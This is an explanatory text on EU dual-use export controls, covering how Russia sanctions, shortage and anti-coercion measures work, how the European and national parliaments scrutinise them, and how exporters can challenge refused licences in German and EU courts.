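Governments have good reasons to keep their discretion, too. Licensing decisions often depend on intelligence that a state does not want to share, and the Regulation's exceptions to the duty to inform allow for this. National measures can also be fast. The Dutch order of September 2024 took effect five days after the minister signed it, while the first 500-series entries took almost six months from the governments' notification. If nearly all the companies that make a product are in one country, a national control on it does little to distort competition inside the EU.

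The argument from intelligence is stronger for individual licences, where the evidence concerns a particular buyer, than for national lists, which the Commission publishes anyway. Speed is not a decisive objection to consulting on lists, because governments already complete other consultations in ten working days. The Commission's case is therefore better for lists than for licences, and a short consultation before a state adopts a new list would be a small burden on governments. Requiring others to approve the list would be a much greater burden, since it could recreate the veto that national lists help governments avoid.

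## When are exports restricted through sanctions or emergency trade measures instead?

To stop every EU company from selling sensitive goods to a particular country, governments use sanctions, which the treaties call restrictive measures and which any government can veto. National controls and Annex I entries do not impose such a ban. Two trade laws, the common export rules and the anti-coercion instrument, also let the EU restrict exports by majority vote in special circumstances.

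### Two legal acts for one sanction

The Council adopts a trade sanction in two steps, usually on the same day. The first is a foreign-policy decision, such as *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/508* (2026), adopted on 23 April 2026. Its legal basis is Article 29 TEU, which lets the Council define the EU's approach to a country or theme. The High Representative, the EU's foreign-policy chief, proposed the decision, and any one government could have blocked it by objecting.

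A foreign-policy decision binds governments but not companies, so the Council also adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), which applies directly to every company in the EU. It did so under Article 215 TFEU, on a joint proposal from the High Representative and the Commission. The regulation needed only a qualified majority, as the Polish defence site Portal Obronny explains in *22. pakiet unijnych sankcji wobec Moskwy*. The Council only has to inform Parliament.

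The majority vote rarely matters, because the governments have already agreed on the substance. Some sanctions, such as arms embargoes and travel bans, need no EU regulation because governments carry them out through their own laws.

The EU has adopted its sanctions on Russia in packages. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen usually announces them, but the High Representative formally proposes the decision. According to Portal Obronny, governments usually need a few weeks to a month and a half to agree. They took about six weeks to agree on the 21st package, which von der Leyen proposed on 9 June 2026 (Politis, *EU agrees 21st sanctions package against Russia, its largest in four years*, 2026). The April package took longer, as a draft list of companies for it in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending Decision 2014/512/CFSP* (2026) dates from 27 February, eight weeks before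 the final vote.

One objection can delay or weaken a sanctions package but need not block it, because governments can postpone the contested item and adopt the rest. A dispute over liquefied natural gas held up a package for several weeks in 2026 (Defence24, *EU's 22nd sanctions proposal targets former soldiers, banks and sports*). The July package temporarily exempts some shipments of Russian liquefied gas to countries outside the EU (Council of the EU, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014*, 2026). The stated reason is the energy supply of certain partner countries. The 22nd package, which the Commission presented on 23 November 2026, also needs unanimous approval (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine government welcomes newly proposed EU sanctions package*).

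### What the Russia regulation bans

Most of the EU's restrictions on trade with Russia are in the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014), which the Council amends with each sanctions package. At first, the regulation banned dual-use exports only for military use or military end-users, according to Sanctio's summary, *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014*. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council extended the ban to civilian buyers.

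Article 2 now prohibits selling, supplying, transferring or exporting dual-use goods and technology to anyone in Russia or for use there. It also prohibits related repairs, training, brokering and finance, and the licensing of related patents and trade secrets. If the German milling machine is in Annex I, its maker cannot sell one to a Russian turbine company, service one it sold years ago, or license a Russian firm to build one.

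The ban has two kinds of exception. An exporter can use an exemption, for example for a medical emergency, without asking permission first, but must declare this to customs and notify its national authority the first time it supplies each recipient. For other purposes, such as maritime safety, civil nuclear safety or supplies to embassies, the exporter must apply for permission. The Council of the EU has narrowed the exceptions. Its March 2022 text exempted software updates and consumer devices such as phones, but by February 2025 exporters needed permission for both.

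An exemption lifts only the sanction, so a company that sends an Annex I item to a Russian hospital under an exemption in the Russia regulation may still need an ordinary export licence under the Dual-Use Regulation.

Russia's armed forces also use many goods that are not sensitive enough for Annex I. The Council lists these in Annex VII of the Russia regulation, which covers goods and technology that "might contribute to Russia's military and technological enhancement". Annex VII has its own numbering and begins with electronics, according to the text on the legal database Better Regulation. In April 2026 the Council added laboratory glassware and certain lubricants, and in July it added nickel powders, self-adhesive films used in aerospace, and small motors for drones. Few of these would make sense in Annex I, because requiring a licence to export adhesive film to any country would burden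 many exporters for little gain in security.

### Companies with military links

Annex IV of the regulation lists companies and other organisations that support Russia's military industry. The Council added 15 Russian entities on 25 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026).

EU companies already could not send dual-use goods to these 15, since the general ban covers everyone in Russia. Listing removes most of the exceptions to that ban. An authority can still permit a sale to a listed company if it is needed to deal with an urgent threat to health, safety or the environment. The only other exception was for old contracts, and the deadline for using it passed in May 2022.

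A company outside Russia can normally buy Annex VII goods from the EU without a licence, but once it is listed, no EU company may sell it those goods or anything in Annex I. The Council lists firms that pass goods on to Russia and removes firms that change their behaviour. In November it delisted one that had given "credible assurances" that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia, which suggests that the firm was outside the country.

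The Council added 45 names to the list in October 2025, 60 in April 2026 and 51 in July, before the 15 in November. The April additions start at number 862 in the draft, so the list probably now has close to 1,000 entries.

Listing individual firms does not work well if new ones can take their place. In 2023 the Council gave itself a last-resort power to ban exports of particular goods to a whole country if there is a continuing and particularly high risk that traders will use that country to evade the sanctions (EUR-Lex). It first used the power in April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan. In the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyz imports from the EU of the goods that Russia most needs for its weapons were almost 800% higher than before the war, and Kyrgyz exports of the same goods to Russia were 1,200% higher.

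The ban on exports to Kyrgyzstan covers two customs categories, machining centres for metal and equipment for transmitting voice and data. A German company can no longer sell a machining centre to any Kyrgyz workshop, even one that would not send it on to Russia. The trade figures are strong evidence that goods were passing through Kyrgyzstan to Russia, but they don't show whether a particular buyer was involved. Under the Dual-Use Regulation, an authority would normally examine that buyer before refusing to authorise the export.

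### How Annex I feeds into sanctions

Article 1 of the Russia regulation defines dual-use goods and technology as the items listed in Annex I to the Dual-Use Regulation. When the Commission changes Annex I, it therefore also changes what EU companies may sell to Russia.

For example, the Commission added data-centre chips in its 2026 update. From 20 November 2026, an EU company that sells one to Japan needs a licence or must meet the conditions of a general one. Selling the same chip to Russia is now banned, subject to the exceptions.

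The link reverses the 1994 arrangement, because a trade regulation now supplies the list for a foreign-policy ban. Parliament therefore has some indirect influence over the sanctions. If it had objected to the delegated act, the new chips would have stayed out of both Annex I and the Article 2 ban on Russia, although Annex VII might still have covered them.

Governments agreed unanimously to tie the ban to Annex I, and all 27 accepted the commitments behind the new entries, so they have little reason to complain that the Commission has taken over their sanctions policy. The link is more awkward when the Commission removes an item, because this narrows part of a sanction without a unanimous vote. However, the National Law Review points out that removal from Annex I does not mean a company can export the item to Russia. The item may also be in Annex VII, and only the Council can take it off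 that list. When the 2026 update raised the threshold for some industrial lasers, exporters could sell them freely to most countries, but they still had to check the Russia regulation before selling them to Russia.

Annex VII also depends partly on the Commission, because it uses most of the definitions in Annex I. A change to one of those definitions could alter what the Council's list covers.

The Council built its sanctions on Belarus in the same way, with a ban that follows Annex I and a separate list of advanced technology (Council of the EU, *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/392*, 2025). The Iran sanctions also refer to Annex I but leave out some items, including some encryption equipment for public telephone and internet services (Council of the EU, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/759*, 2026). The same regulation lists further goods, many of which fall just outside the technical limits in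 Annex I. The Council can therefore adjust how its sanctions on a particular country use Annex I, but only by unanimous agreement.

### How a ban differs from a licence requirement

The Russia sanctions differ from an ordinary Annex I control in these ways:

| | Annex I licence requirement | Russia sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Exports to every country outside the EU | Russia, named companies elsewhere and certain exports to Kyrgyzstan |
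| Authority's discretion | Weighs each application | May allow only certain purposes, and must refuse some sales |
| Duration | No end date | Until 31 July 2027, unless the Council renews them |
| Effect of one government's veto | Can keep an item out of the 500 series, but cannot block a change to the Regulation | Can block new sanctions or prevent renewal |

For an exporter, the most important difference is how much discretion the authority has. It can approve or refuse an application to sell to India. Sales to Russia are prohibited unless they fit an exception, and even then the authority must refuse permission if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the goods might have a military end use. In both cases the authority follows the procedures of the Dual-Use Regulation, and its permission is valid throughout the EU.

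Sanctions can also cover activities that do not involve a listed item. In September 2025 the Commission proposed banning AI and high-performance computing services for Russia, as Bayer and Payne report in *Details of the EU's proposed 19th Russia sanctions package*. Such a ban would stop a European company from renting computing power to a Russian customer, even if no chip left the EU.

The economic sanctions on Russia expire unless governments renew them unanimously, so each government gets a second chance to veto them. Until 2026 the Council renewed them for six months at a time. After EU leaders agreed to a longer period at their June summit, it extended them for twelve months (EEAS, *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*, 2026), the first full-year renewal according to Reform.news' *European Union Extends Russia Sanctions by One Year*. A government that wants concessions can now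 threaten to block renewal once a year instead of twice. Each government can also block lifting the sanctions early, because that requires unanimity too.

If the Council failed to renew the sanctions, exporters would still need a licence to send Annex I items to Russia, and national authorities could still refuse one. Most Annex VII goods could be exported freely. The catch-all control for military uses would restrict few of them, because it depends on an arms embargo, and the EU's arms embargo on Russia would expire with the same foreign-policy decision. Because renewal requires unanimity, the stricter Russia ban is much less secure than the licence requirement.

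### Export authorisations in a shortage

The common export rules are now in Regulation 2015/479, the successor to the 1969 regulation in *Werner*. Article 5 lets the Commission require an export authorisation when a shortage of essential products threatens or has begun and the EU's interests call for immediate action. The Commission can do this at a member state's request or on its own initiative.

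The Commission adopts the measure as an implementing act, which carries out an existing law without changing it. A committee of national officials can block the measure by qualified majority. In urgent cases the Commission can put it into force before consulting the committee. Parliament is notified but cannot block it. An emergency measure under Article 5 lapses after six weeks unless the Commission replaces it with a longer one under Article 6.

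The Commission used these powers in March 2020, when hospitals were short of protective equipment. It required companies to obtain authorisation from national authorities to export masks, gloves, face shields and protective clothing. The measure expired after six weeks, and a narrower one replaced it for another 30 days.

In January 2021 the Commission also required authorisation for exports of Covid-19 vaccines. This time national authorities had to send it their draft decisions and follow its opinion if it disagreed. This gave the Commission a power over individual exports that it has never had under the Dual-Use Regulation. In March, Italy blocked the export of about 250,000 doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine to Australia, and the Commission did not object. The scheme ended on 31 December 2021.

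Under Article 5 of Regulation 2015/479, the Commission can require export licences to keep scarce goods in the EU, but not to keep plentiful goods away from a dangerous buyer. AI chips might come under Article 5 if Europe ran short of them. Under the EU's Chips Act of 2023, a board of national representatives advises the Commission during a chip crisis on whether the shortage could justify measures under Regulation 2015/479.

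The Commission has continued to consider export restrictions to protect supplies. In November 2025 Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič announced that it was preparing a measure to keep more aluminium scrap in the EU for European industry, as recyclers there compete for it with foreign buyers. This aim is more commercial than keeping masks for hospitals, so the measure would be harder to present as an emergency response.

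### The anti-coercion instrument

Regulation 2023/2675, which has applied since 27 December 2023, lets the EU respond when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. The Commission proposed it in December 2021, as Lithuanian companies were reporting that China had stopped clearing their goods through customs in a dispute over Taiwan.

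The Commission first examines the case, which normally takes no more than four months. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council to confirm this by qualified majority, usually within eight to ten weeks. The EU then tries to persuade the other country to stop. If that fails, the Commission can adopt countermeasures, subject to a vote in a committee of national officials. Parliament helped to write the regulation but has no vote on using it.

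The countermeasures can include tariffs, limits on access to public contracts and restrictions on exports. In principle the EU could block sales of chip-making machines to a country that was coercing it, even if several governments voted against this. Under Article 215 any one of them could veto the same restriction. But the instrument is a poor substitute for sanctions. It applies only if the other country has tried to force a decision through economic pressure, so an invasion or a missile programme would not be enough. The response must also be proportionate to the harm and end when the coercion ends.

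Governments have not been eager to use the instrument, even though it requires only a majority vote. The EU did not use it against US tariffs in 2025, and the two sides reached a trade deal that July. In January 2026 President Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland, and French President Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to use the instrument. Trump withdrew the threat within days, before the EU had taken the first formal step.

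## How much control do parliaments have?

The European Parliament is a co-legislator on dual-use exports, but it has much less say over how the Commission and national governments apply the rules. It can reject an update of Annex I but cannot amend one, and it takes no part in licensing. It can only give its opinion on sanctions. National parliaments can question their own ministers about licences, but how much they learn depends on the country.

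### What Parliament won in 2021

The Commission's 2016 proposal was largely about surveillance technology. European companies had sold monitoring equipment to repressive governments, and the Commission wanted the EU to be able to control such exports without waiting for the international export control regimes to act. Parliament broadly agreed, and wanted stronger human rights rules and more public information about licences. But it also wanted to exempt encryption, which human rights defenders use to protect themselves.

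Governments were more reluctant, and the Council's negotiating position of June 2019 left out the main surveillance proposals. Talks began that October and took almost 13 months. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green, led for Parliament. The European Parliament and Council of the EU settled on a text in November 2020, which fell well short of the original plans:

| Issue | What the Commission or Parliament wanted | What the Regulation contains |
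|---|---|---|
| Surveillance items | A separate EU list that did not depend on the regimes | No separate list; the Commission publishes items only if every member state would require a licence |
| Catch-all for human rights | Any unlisted dual-use item | Unlisted cyber-surveillance items only |
| Checks on customers | A duty on exporters to carry them out | A duty to report what the checks reveal |
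| Licensing deadline | 30 days | None |
| Public reporting | Detailed figures on licences | An annual report with figures by type of item, destination and member state |

Parliament did best on licensing data, which governments had supplied voluntarily since 2013 and which the Regulation obliged them to supply. *Review of dual-use export controls* (Immenkamp, 2017), a briefing from Parliament's research service last updated in July 2021, also counts as gains the definition of cyber-surveillance technology as dual-use and the use of human rights violations as an explicit reason for controls. But Amnesty International called the deal "a missed opportunity".

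Amnesty had a point, but Parliament was in a weak bargaining position. If the talks had failed, the 2009 regulation would have stayed in force, which most governments could have accepted. Parliament wanted change more than they did, and it had little to offer in return.

Liesje Schreinemacher, a Dutch liberal, was one of the members who followed the negotiations for their political groups. She later became trade minister and signed the first Dutch controls on chip-making equipment.

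### Objecting to a new control list

To object to the Commission's new version of Annex I within the two-month period, Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720), however many attend, so absences and abstentions have the same effect as votes against objecting.

The threshold for blocking an act is high, but Parliament can reach it. In November 2025 it rejected motions from the Left and the Socialists and Democrats against a delegated act on the definition of prohibited weapons (minutes in European Parliament, *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)*, 2025). In July 2026 it blocked an act on biofuels by 388 votes to 248, with 24 abstentions (HowTheyVote.eu, *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)*, 2026).

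Every annual update of Annex I since 2021 has taken effect, including the one of November 2026, so Parliament has never blocked one under the present Regulation. The tracking site Parltrack also records that there was no objection to individual updates, such as the one of October 2021 (*List of dual-use items*). There is no sign of an objection under the 2009 regulation either.

The two institutions rarely use this power in any field. *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, an article on a London School of Economics blog, discussed their reluctance about a decade ago. Parliament has some further reasons to hold back on Annex I.

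An objection can only keep the old list in place, so it does not help members who think the EU controls too few surveillance tools. The power is useful mainly to members who think a new control goes too far, but most of the pressure in Parliament has been for stricter controls.

The Commission also puts all its changes into one act that replaces the whole annex. If Parliament had objected in 2026 because of the threshold for data-centre chips, it would also have blocked the tighter control on machines that build DNA. The Commission could avoid this by putting the 500 series in a separate act. It has split up an update before, in February 2023, when it adopted an extra act just for items from the Australia Group.

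In practice, members also have less than the full two months to examine an act. According to Parltrack, the Commission adopted an act on 23 February 2023, and Parliament announced its referral to the trade committee on 15 March, 20 days later. In 2021 the gap was 21 days. Members can start earlier if they read the drafts that the Commission sends them before adoption, as it did in June 2025.

Scrutiny in these weeks does not catch every technical mistake. In July 2026 the European Commission prepared an act to correct eight language versions of the Regulation, including the Swedish text, which had the wrong type of filter in one of the 2025 entries on chip-making equipment. A mistake like this can change which machines need a licence in one country, although it would be unreasonable to expect politicians to check technical details in 24 languages.

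### The renewal of the Commission's power

Either Parliament or the Council can also oppose the renewal of the Commission's power to update the lists, which otherwise renews automatically every five years. Under Article 18 of the European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021), the Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before each period ends, and any opposition must come at least three months before the end.

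In 2026 the steps happened in the wrong order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September 2021 | The first five-year period begins |
| 9 December 2025 | The Commission's report is due |
| 9 June 2026 | Deadline for Parliament or the Council to oppose renewal |
| 24 July 2026 | The Commission sends its report |
| 9 September 2026 | The second five-year period begins |
| 14 September 2026 | The Commission adopts the new Annex I |

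The European Commission's *The delegation of power to adopt delegated acts conferred on the Commission* (2026) was more than seven months late. It should have given both institutions six months to consider the matter, but it arrived over six weeks after 9 June, the deadline for opposing renewal. It concludes that there is "a clear need for a tacit extension", but by then the extension could no longer be stopped. Only an objection by the deadline could have done so, and there is no sign that either institution made one.

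The Commission could adopt the updated list on 14 September 2026, five days into the second period, only because its power had been renewed.

A challenge to the list on the ground that the renewal lacked a timely report would probably fail, even though the report is meant to inform the renewal decision. Article 18 makes renewal depend on the absence of opposition and attaches no consequence to a late report. Parliament and the Council knew the deadline and could have opposed renewal even without the report. They also had two months to object to the September act itself and did not.

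Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's delegated power at any time. In Parliament, this takes a majority of all members, as an objection does. Revocation would leave the existing lists in force, but every later change to Annex I would need a full law, and few members would want to legislate on details such as laser thresholds. Threatening to revoke the power is more useful than revoking it, for example to make the Commission publish the commitments behind the 500 series.

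The report would not have helped members much even if it had come on time. It has two pages of text, most of which describe the legal background and list the seven delegated acts adopted up to December 2025. Six of these changed Annex I, and the other removed Russia from the general licences. The report devotes half a sentence to the new practice of adding items that no regime has adopted. It does not discuss whether the Regulation allows the new controls or how they affect exporters. The next renewal is due in September 2031, and the deadline for opposing it is in June of that year.

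### What Parliament learns about licensing

Parliament does not see individual licence applications or decisions. Its main regular source is the annual report that the Commission must publish under Article 26. The Commission had issued only two reports under the new rules by June 2026, almost five years after the Regulation took effect. The European Commission (2022) had published an earlier report in the old format. The delays were long in every case:

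| Year of the figures | Date of the report | Time since the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 September 2022 | 20 months |
| 2022 | 30 January 2025 | 25 months |
| 2024 | 25 June 2026 | 18 months |

The new method for collecting data caused part of the longest delay. National experts met seven times in 2022 to work on it, and the Commission published the guidelines only in January 2024. The figures for 2023 were due separately in early 2025.

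If reports keep taking about 18 months, Parliament will have to wait until mid-2028 for figures on the first full year of controls on advanced chips. By then, the Commission may have changed the entries for those chips twice.

The reports have become more detailed. They divide Annex I into 52 types of item and show, for instance, that 233 of the 320 applications for cyber-surveillance exports in 2024 were for systems that intercept telecommunications. Total refusals fell from 813 in 2022 to 487 in 2024. But the reports do not name buyers or give the reasons for particular refusals, so a reader cannot tell whether the number fell because governments became more lenient or because exporters became more careful.

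The largest gap concerns global licences, which made up 47% of the authorised value in 2024. The European Commission does not break their value down by item or destination, partly because practices differ between member states. The Commission acknowledges that its ranking of destinations therefore understates sales to Taiwan, Brazil, Singapore and Israel. A member of Parliament could not use the report to work out the value of chip-making equipment licensed for Taiwan.

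Most other information stays with officials. The licensing authorities share information about licence refusals and suspicious buyers through a secure electronic system, and the Regulation makes their exchanges confidential. Parliament has a right to information about the system's "budget, development and functioning", but not about its contents.

The European Parliament has slightly better access to the Dual-Use Coordination Group. Under a 2016 agreement between the institutions, Parliament's experts can attend the meetings that prepare delegated acts. According to the European Commission, observers from Parliament attended a special session in July 2022, where the German licensing office explained the main changes to the list. The group met eight times in 2024. The public account of those meetings lists topics such as the definition of an exporter, but not what any government argued or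 what the group decided.

Parliament can also investigate. In 2022 it set up a committee of inquiry into Pegasus, a spyware program that several governments had used against politicians and journalists. The Commission appeared before the committee. Such committees can ask governments for evidence, but governments can refuse on grounds of secrecy or national security.

### Sanctions and foreign policy

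When the Council restricts exports through sanctions, Parliament's rights come mainly from Article 36 TEU. The High Representative must regularly consult Parliament on the main aspects and basic choices of foreign policy, keep it informed, and make sure its views are "duly taken into consideration". Members can question the Council and the High Representative and make recommendations to them. Parliament debates progress in foreign policy twice a year.

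None of this gives Parliament a vote on a particular measure. Even if all 720 members opposed a new ban on exports to Russia, the Council could still adopt it. The High Representative has to consult Parliament on basic choices, but does not have to consult it on each package of sanctions.

The European Parliament uses the rights it has, for example by adopting resolutions in early 2026 on the EU's defence policy and on using sanctions against people who commit abuses with impunity (European Parliament, 2026). The Council can ignore such resolutions. They are likely to have the most influence when some governments already want the same thing and can cite Parliament's support.

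### National parliaments

According to the preamble of the Dual-Use Regulation, as reproduced by EU Monitor, the draft went to the national parliaments. For most EU laws, they can then object that member states could do the job better themselves, and if enough parliaments object, the Commission must review its proposal. This check does not apply in areas where the EU has exclusive power, such as trade policy. National parliaments could therefore comment on the draft, but they had no formal way to slow it down.

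National parliaments have influence over their own ministers, especially when the Council decides by unanimity. A parliament that persuades its government to oppose a sanction can stop it, but a government that opposes a trade law may be outvoted. The European Parliament's vote on trade laws is supposed to make up for this loss of influence. The 500 series is unusual because its items depend on commitments that each government accepted separately. Any national parliament that knew about a commitment in time could have pressed its government to withhold it.

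National law mostly governs how parliaments oversee export licences, and the best-known rules are about weapons. In 2014 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in a case that three Green members of the Bundestag had brought after reports of a planned tank sale to Saudi Arabia. It held that the government must tell members who ask whether it has approved a particular arms export, and give basic facts such as the type and number of weapons, the recipient country and the value. But the government does not have to explain its reasons or discuss an application before deciding on it.

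The German case did not concern dual-use items, but the same balance would be reasonable for them. Releasing company names and values might, however, do more damage to a firm selling machine tools in a competitive civil market than to a tank maker with one government customer.

The parties in Sweden's parliament nominate members of an Export Control Council. The council advises the licensing agency in confidence on selected cases, mostly sales of military equipment, before the agency makes the final decision. Members can therefore influence a sale while it can still be stopped, but they cannot tell the public what they have heard, so voters cannot judge how well they did the job.

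The Dutch chip controls followed the more usual pattern, in which a minister informs parliament and then acts. In the three months between Schreinemacher's letter and her order, the Dutch parliament could question her or pass a motion, and as a last resort it could have withdrawn its confidence in her.

### Secrecy, speed and scrutiny

Officials have good reasons to keep individual cases secret. A licence application can contain trade secrets, and competitors would like to know who is buying what. A refusal may rest on intelligence from another country, which might stop sharing it after a leak. Publishing the name of a refused buyer could alert a procurement network, which could then set up a new company.

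As with national lists, these reasons are much weaker for Annex I because it is public. They do not justify keeping the text of the governments' commitments secret once the items are on the list, or publishing figures 18 months late. By then most of the commercial sensitivity has gone, and a shorter delay would do little harm.

A more serious argument against scrutiny of the list is that it takes time. In the 67 days between the adoption of the 2026 update and the start of the new controls, foreign buyers knew which chips and machines would soon need a licence and could try to buy them first. The authorities could use catch-all or national controls in the meantime, but only where those rules allowed. A longer period for objections would give buyers more time to do this.

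The EU could extend the urgent procedure in Article 19, which now covers only the removal of destinations from general licences, to new entries in Annex I. New controls would then apply immediately, and Parliament and the Council would both keep their veto. However, exporters would have no time to prepare and might have to stop a shipment because of a control that was repealed two months later. The Commission could reserve the procedure for items that buyers are likely to stockpile.

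More scrutiny would not necessarily mean better controls. Members of Parliament have few specialists on machine tools or lithography, and companies with a lot of money at stake would lobby them. But officials face lobbying too, and the public sees less of that lobbying. The choice to control a whole technology is also political. Leaving Parliament with a simple veto would be easier to defend if members knew what the governments had promised, and to whom, before the two months began.

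### The evaluation of the Regulation

The Commission began the evaluation required by Article 26 in June 2026, although its 2024 White Paper had suggested doing this in 2025. According to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), the aim is to identify shortcomings in the present system and find ways to improve it. A public consultation ran from 23 July to 15 October, with separate surveys for businesses and researchers.

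The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* lists transparency among the Regulation's aims, along with peace and security, human rights, lighter administration and support for legitimate trade. The Commission has said that the rules may have to change to deal with new security threats and reduce the burden on companies (MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026)). It had not published its findings by early December 2026 and has until 10 September 2028 to report them to Parliament, the Council and the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups.

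The evaluation does not oblige the Commission to propose a new law. Parliament cannot propose one itself, but a majority of its members can ask the Commission to, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. Parliament would probably have more leverage in a new negotiation than it had in 2020, because governments would need its vote to put the 500 series on a firmer legal basis.

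## How can an exporter challenge a control or a refused licence?

Parliaments rarely deal with individual exports, so a company that thinks a control is unlawful has to go to court. If it has been refused a licence, it sues in the member state that refused it. If it objects to an entry in Annex I, it can try to sue the Commission in the EU courts, or ask a national court to refer the question to them. The EU courts can review dual-use controls fully because the controls rest on trade powers. But few exporters sue, and in Germany those who contest a security assessment usually lose.

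### From the licensing office to the court

If the German licensing office, BAFA, refuses to let the milling-machine company sell to India, the company has one month to object. BAFA itself decides on the objection. If BAFA rejects it, the company has another month to sue in the administrative court in Frankfurt. It can usually also sue if BAFA has not decided after three months, which helps because the Dual-Use Regulation sets no deadline for decisions. The losing side needs permission to appeal to the higher administrative court in Hesse, and needs permission again to appeal to the Federal Administrative Court.

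Any of these courts can ask the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling under Article 267 TFEU. A court whose decisions cannot be appealed must ask unless the answer is already clear.

An exporter who wins in court does not necessarily get a licence. The Regulation gives the authority discretion, so judges who find a mistake normally order the authority to decide again, and it may refuse again for better reasons. German law on arms exports is more generous to exporters, entitling them to a licence if the sale would cause little or no danger to the interests that the law protects. In 1996 the Frankfurt court ordered BAFA to license the export of handgun spare parts to Venezuela because it saw no sign of a concrete danger, according to *Freedom of Exporting in Germany* (Hohmann 2018).

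### Does the item need a licence at all?

An exporter's best chance is to argue that it needs no licence. Hindelang (2013) studied about two decades of German rulings in *Die Entwicklung des gerichtlichen Rechtsschutzes im Außenwirtschaftsrecht* and found that exporters who argued this did much better than those who contested BAFA's view of the risks. Judges decide for themselves whether an item meets the description in a control list, and hear technical evidence if they need to. The Frankfurt court took this approach to Annex I in 2005.

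What counts as a "dual-use item" is also a question of law. An Austrian manufacturer sold training aircraft and a flight simulator to Myanmar, which is under an EU arms embargo. The Austrian authority allowed the first deliveries but prohibited the rest, because Myanmar's military pilots would do their basic training on the aircraft. According to *Was sind eigentlich Dual-Use-Güter*, an account of the case by the law firm CMS, the authority also argued that soldiers could use the aircraft for reconnaissance by looking out of the window. The manufacturer replied that, on this reasoning, armed forces could make some use of any product.

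In August 2025 the Austrian Federal Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice how to read the definition of dual-use items (C-538/25). The Austrian court's provisional view was that a possible military use is enough, and that judges should look at the nature of the item rather than the likelihood of military use. This reading fits the words "can be used" in the Regulation's definition, but it also makes the definition very broad, so the real limits on controlling unlisted goods would have to come from the conditions of the catch-all rules.

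An exporter can also lose a challenge because the wording of a list clearly covers its goods. In 2014 the Frankfurt court considered a German company's plan to sell cables made of polyacrylonitrile, a synthetic fibre, to an Iranian textile business. The EU's sanctions regulation on Iran listed this material because it can be made into carbon fibre for nuclear or military uses. The company's expert said nobody would sensibly use these cables for that, since much better materials were widely available. The judges held that the wording clearly covered the cables and that they could not completely rule out a sensitive use. Hohmann reports that a higher court overruled the decision, but that the outcome hardly changed for procedural reasons.

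### How closely do judges examine a security assessment?

German judges are much more cautious when the item is listed and the dispute is about the risk. They check whether BAFA used its discretion, relied on correct facts and reasoned plausibly, but they do not replace its assessment with their own.

In one 1996 case the exporter won because BAFA had not realised that the dual-use rules gave it discretion. In a 2003 case about nuclear-related goods, the Frankfurt court let BAFA consider any real or supposed need that a member state regards as justified by its foreign or security interests. The court also seems to have let BAFA infer a risk of diversion from the goods' suitability for nuclear use. Hindelang objects that all nuclear-related dual-use goods are suitable for nuclear use, so suitability cannot distinguish a dangerous sale from a harmless one.

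In a 2009 case, BAFA refused a licence for goods similar to those it had previously licensed for the same country. It relied on an assessment by Germany's foreign intelligence service that the country was trading more with Pakistan. The judges called this basis "eher dürftig" (rather thin), but held that the assessment was within BAFA's discretion.

The same Frankfurt court hears arms cases, and exporters have done better in some of them. In 2010 BAFA refused a licence for rifles because they might reach an undesirable user. The court held that BAFA had to show concrete facts pointing to that risk, and the exporter won. In 2015, however, a different chamber upheld the refusal of a licence for bulletproof vests for a police unit in Kazakhstan that guarded diplomatic missions. BAFA feared that the police would use the vests in repression. The exporter said that vests weighing 20 kilograms were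 useless for controlling crowds, but the judges thought a well-trained man could wear one.

Hohmann, who represents exporters and seems to have worked on both the vest and the cable cases, thinks the court became more lenient towards BAFA after that chamber took over export cases in about 2013. Two cases are weak evidence of a trend. He also argues that only a concrete danger can justify a refusal, and suggests at one point that military use must be almost certain. That is too strict, because buyers for a missile programme will try to hide their purchases. An authority therefore often cannot prove the end use before the sale, and under *Leifer* it does not have to.

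Hindelang's narrower criticism is more convincing. Judges can leave BAFA to decide how much risk is acceptable and still check whether the facts are true and relevant. In the 2009 case they could have asked for evidence of the growing trade with Pakistan without judging how dangerous it was. The Court of Justice requires something similar when EU institutions have discretion. In a 1991 case about a scientific instrument imported by a Munich university, it held that judges must then check all the more carefully that the authority examined the facts, heard the person concerned and gave adequate reasons. Hindelang found no ruling in which the Court had applied these standards to dual-use licences. If it did, German practice might not meet them.

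### Reasons and secret evidence

A licensing office that applies the Dual-Use Regulation is implementing EU law, so Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy and a fair hearing before an independent court. In *Heylens* (1987), a case about a Belgian football trainer in France, the Court of Justice held that people need to know the reasons for a refusal to decide whether it is worth going to court.

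In 2003 the Frankfurt court required BAFA only to indicate in general terms that it had considered the exporter's interests, not to explain why other interests outweighed them. Hindelang doubts that an exporter can judge from this whether to sue. An exporter could also argue that BAFA had treated a competitor better, but the exporter normally has no access to BAFA's decision on the competitor.

Secret evidence makes a challenge even harder. The leading EU case is *ZZ* (2013), about a man with French and Algerian nationality whom Britain had refused entry on security grounds. The Court of Justice held that national judges must be able to see the evidence and decide whether it has to stay secret. Even if it does, the person must be told the essence of the grounds. An exporter has less at stake than someone barred from a country where his family lives, so a court might accept a shorter summary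 of the grounds, but giving no summary would be hard to justify.

In Germany, the government can withhold a file if disclosure would harm the state. A special panel of judges then reads the file in private, but only to decide whether the government may withhold it. If the panel agrees, neither the exporter nor the judges hearing the case see the file. This saves the exporter from losing on evidence it has never seen. But the judges hearing the case only check whether BAFA's assessment is plausible, so a short official summary of the intelligence may be enough for BAFA to win.

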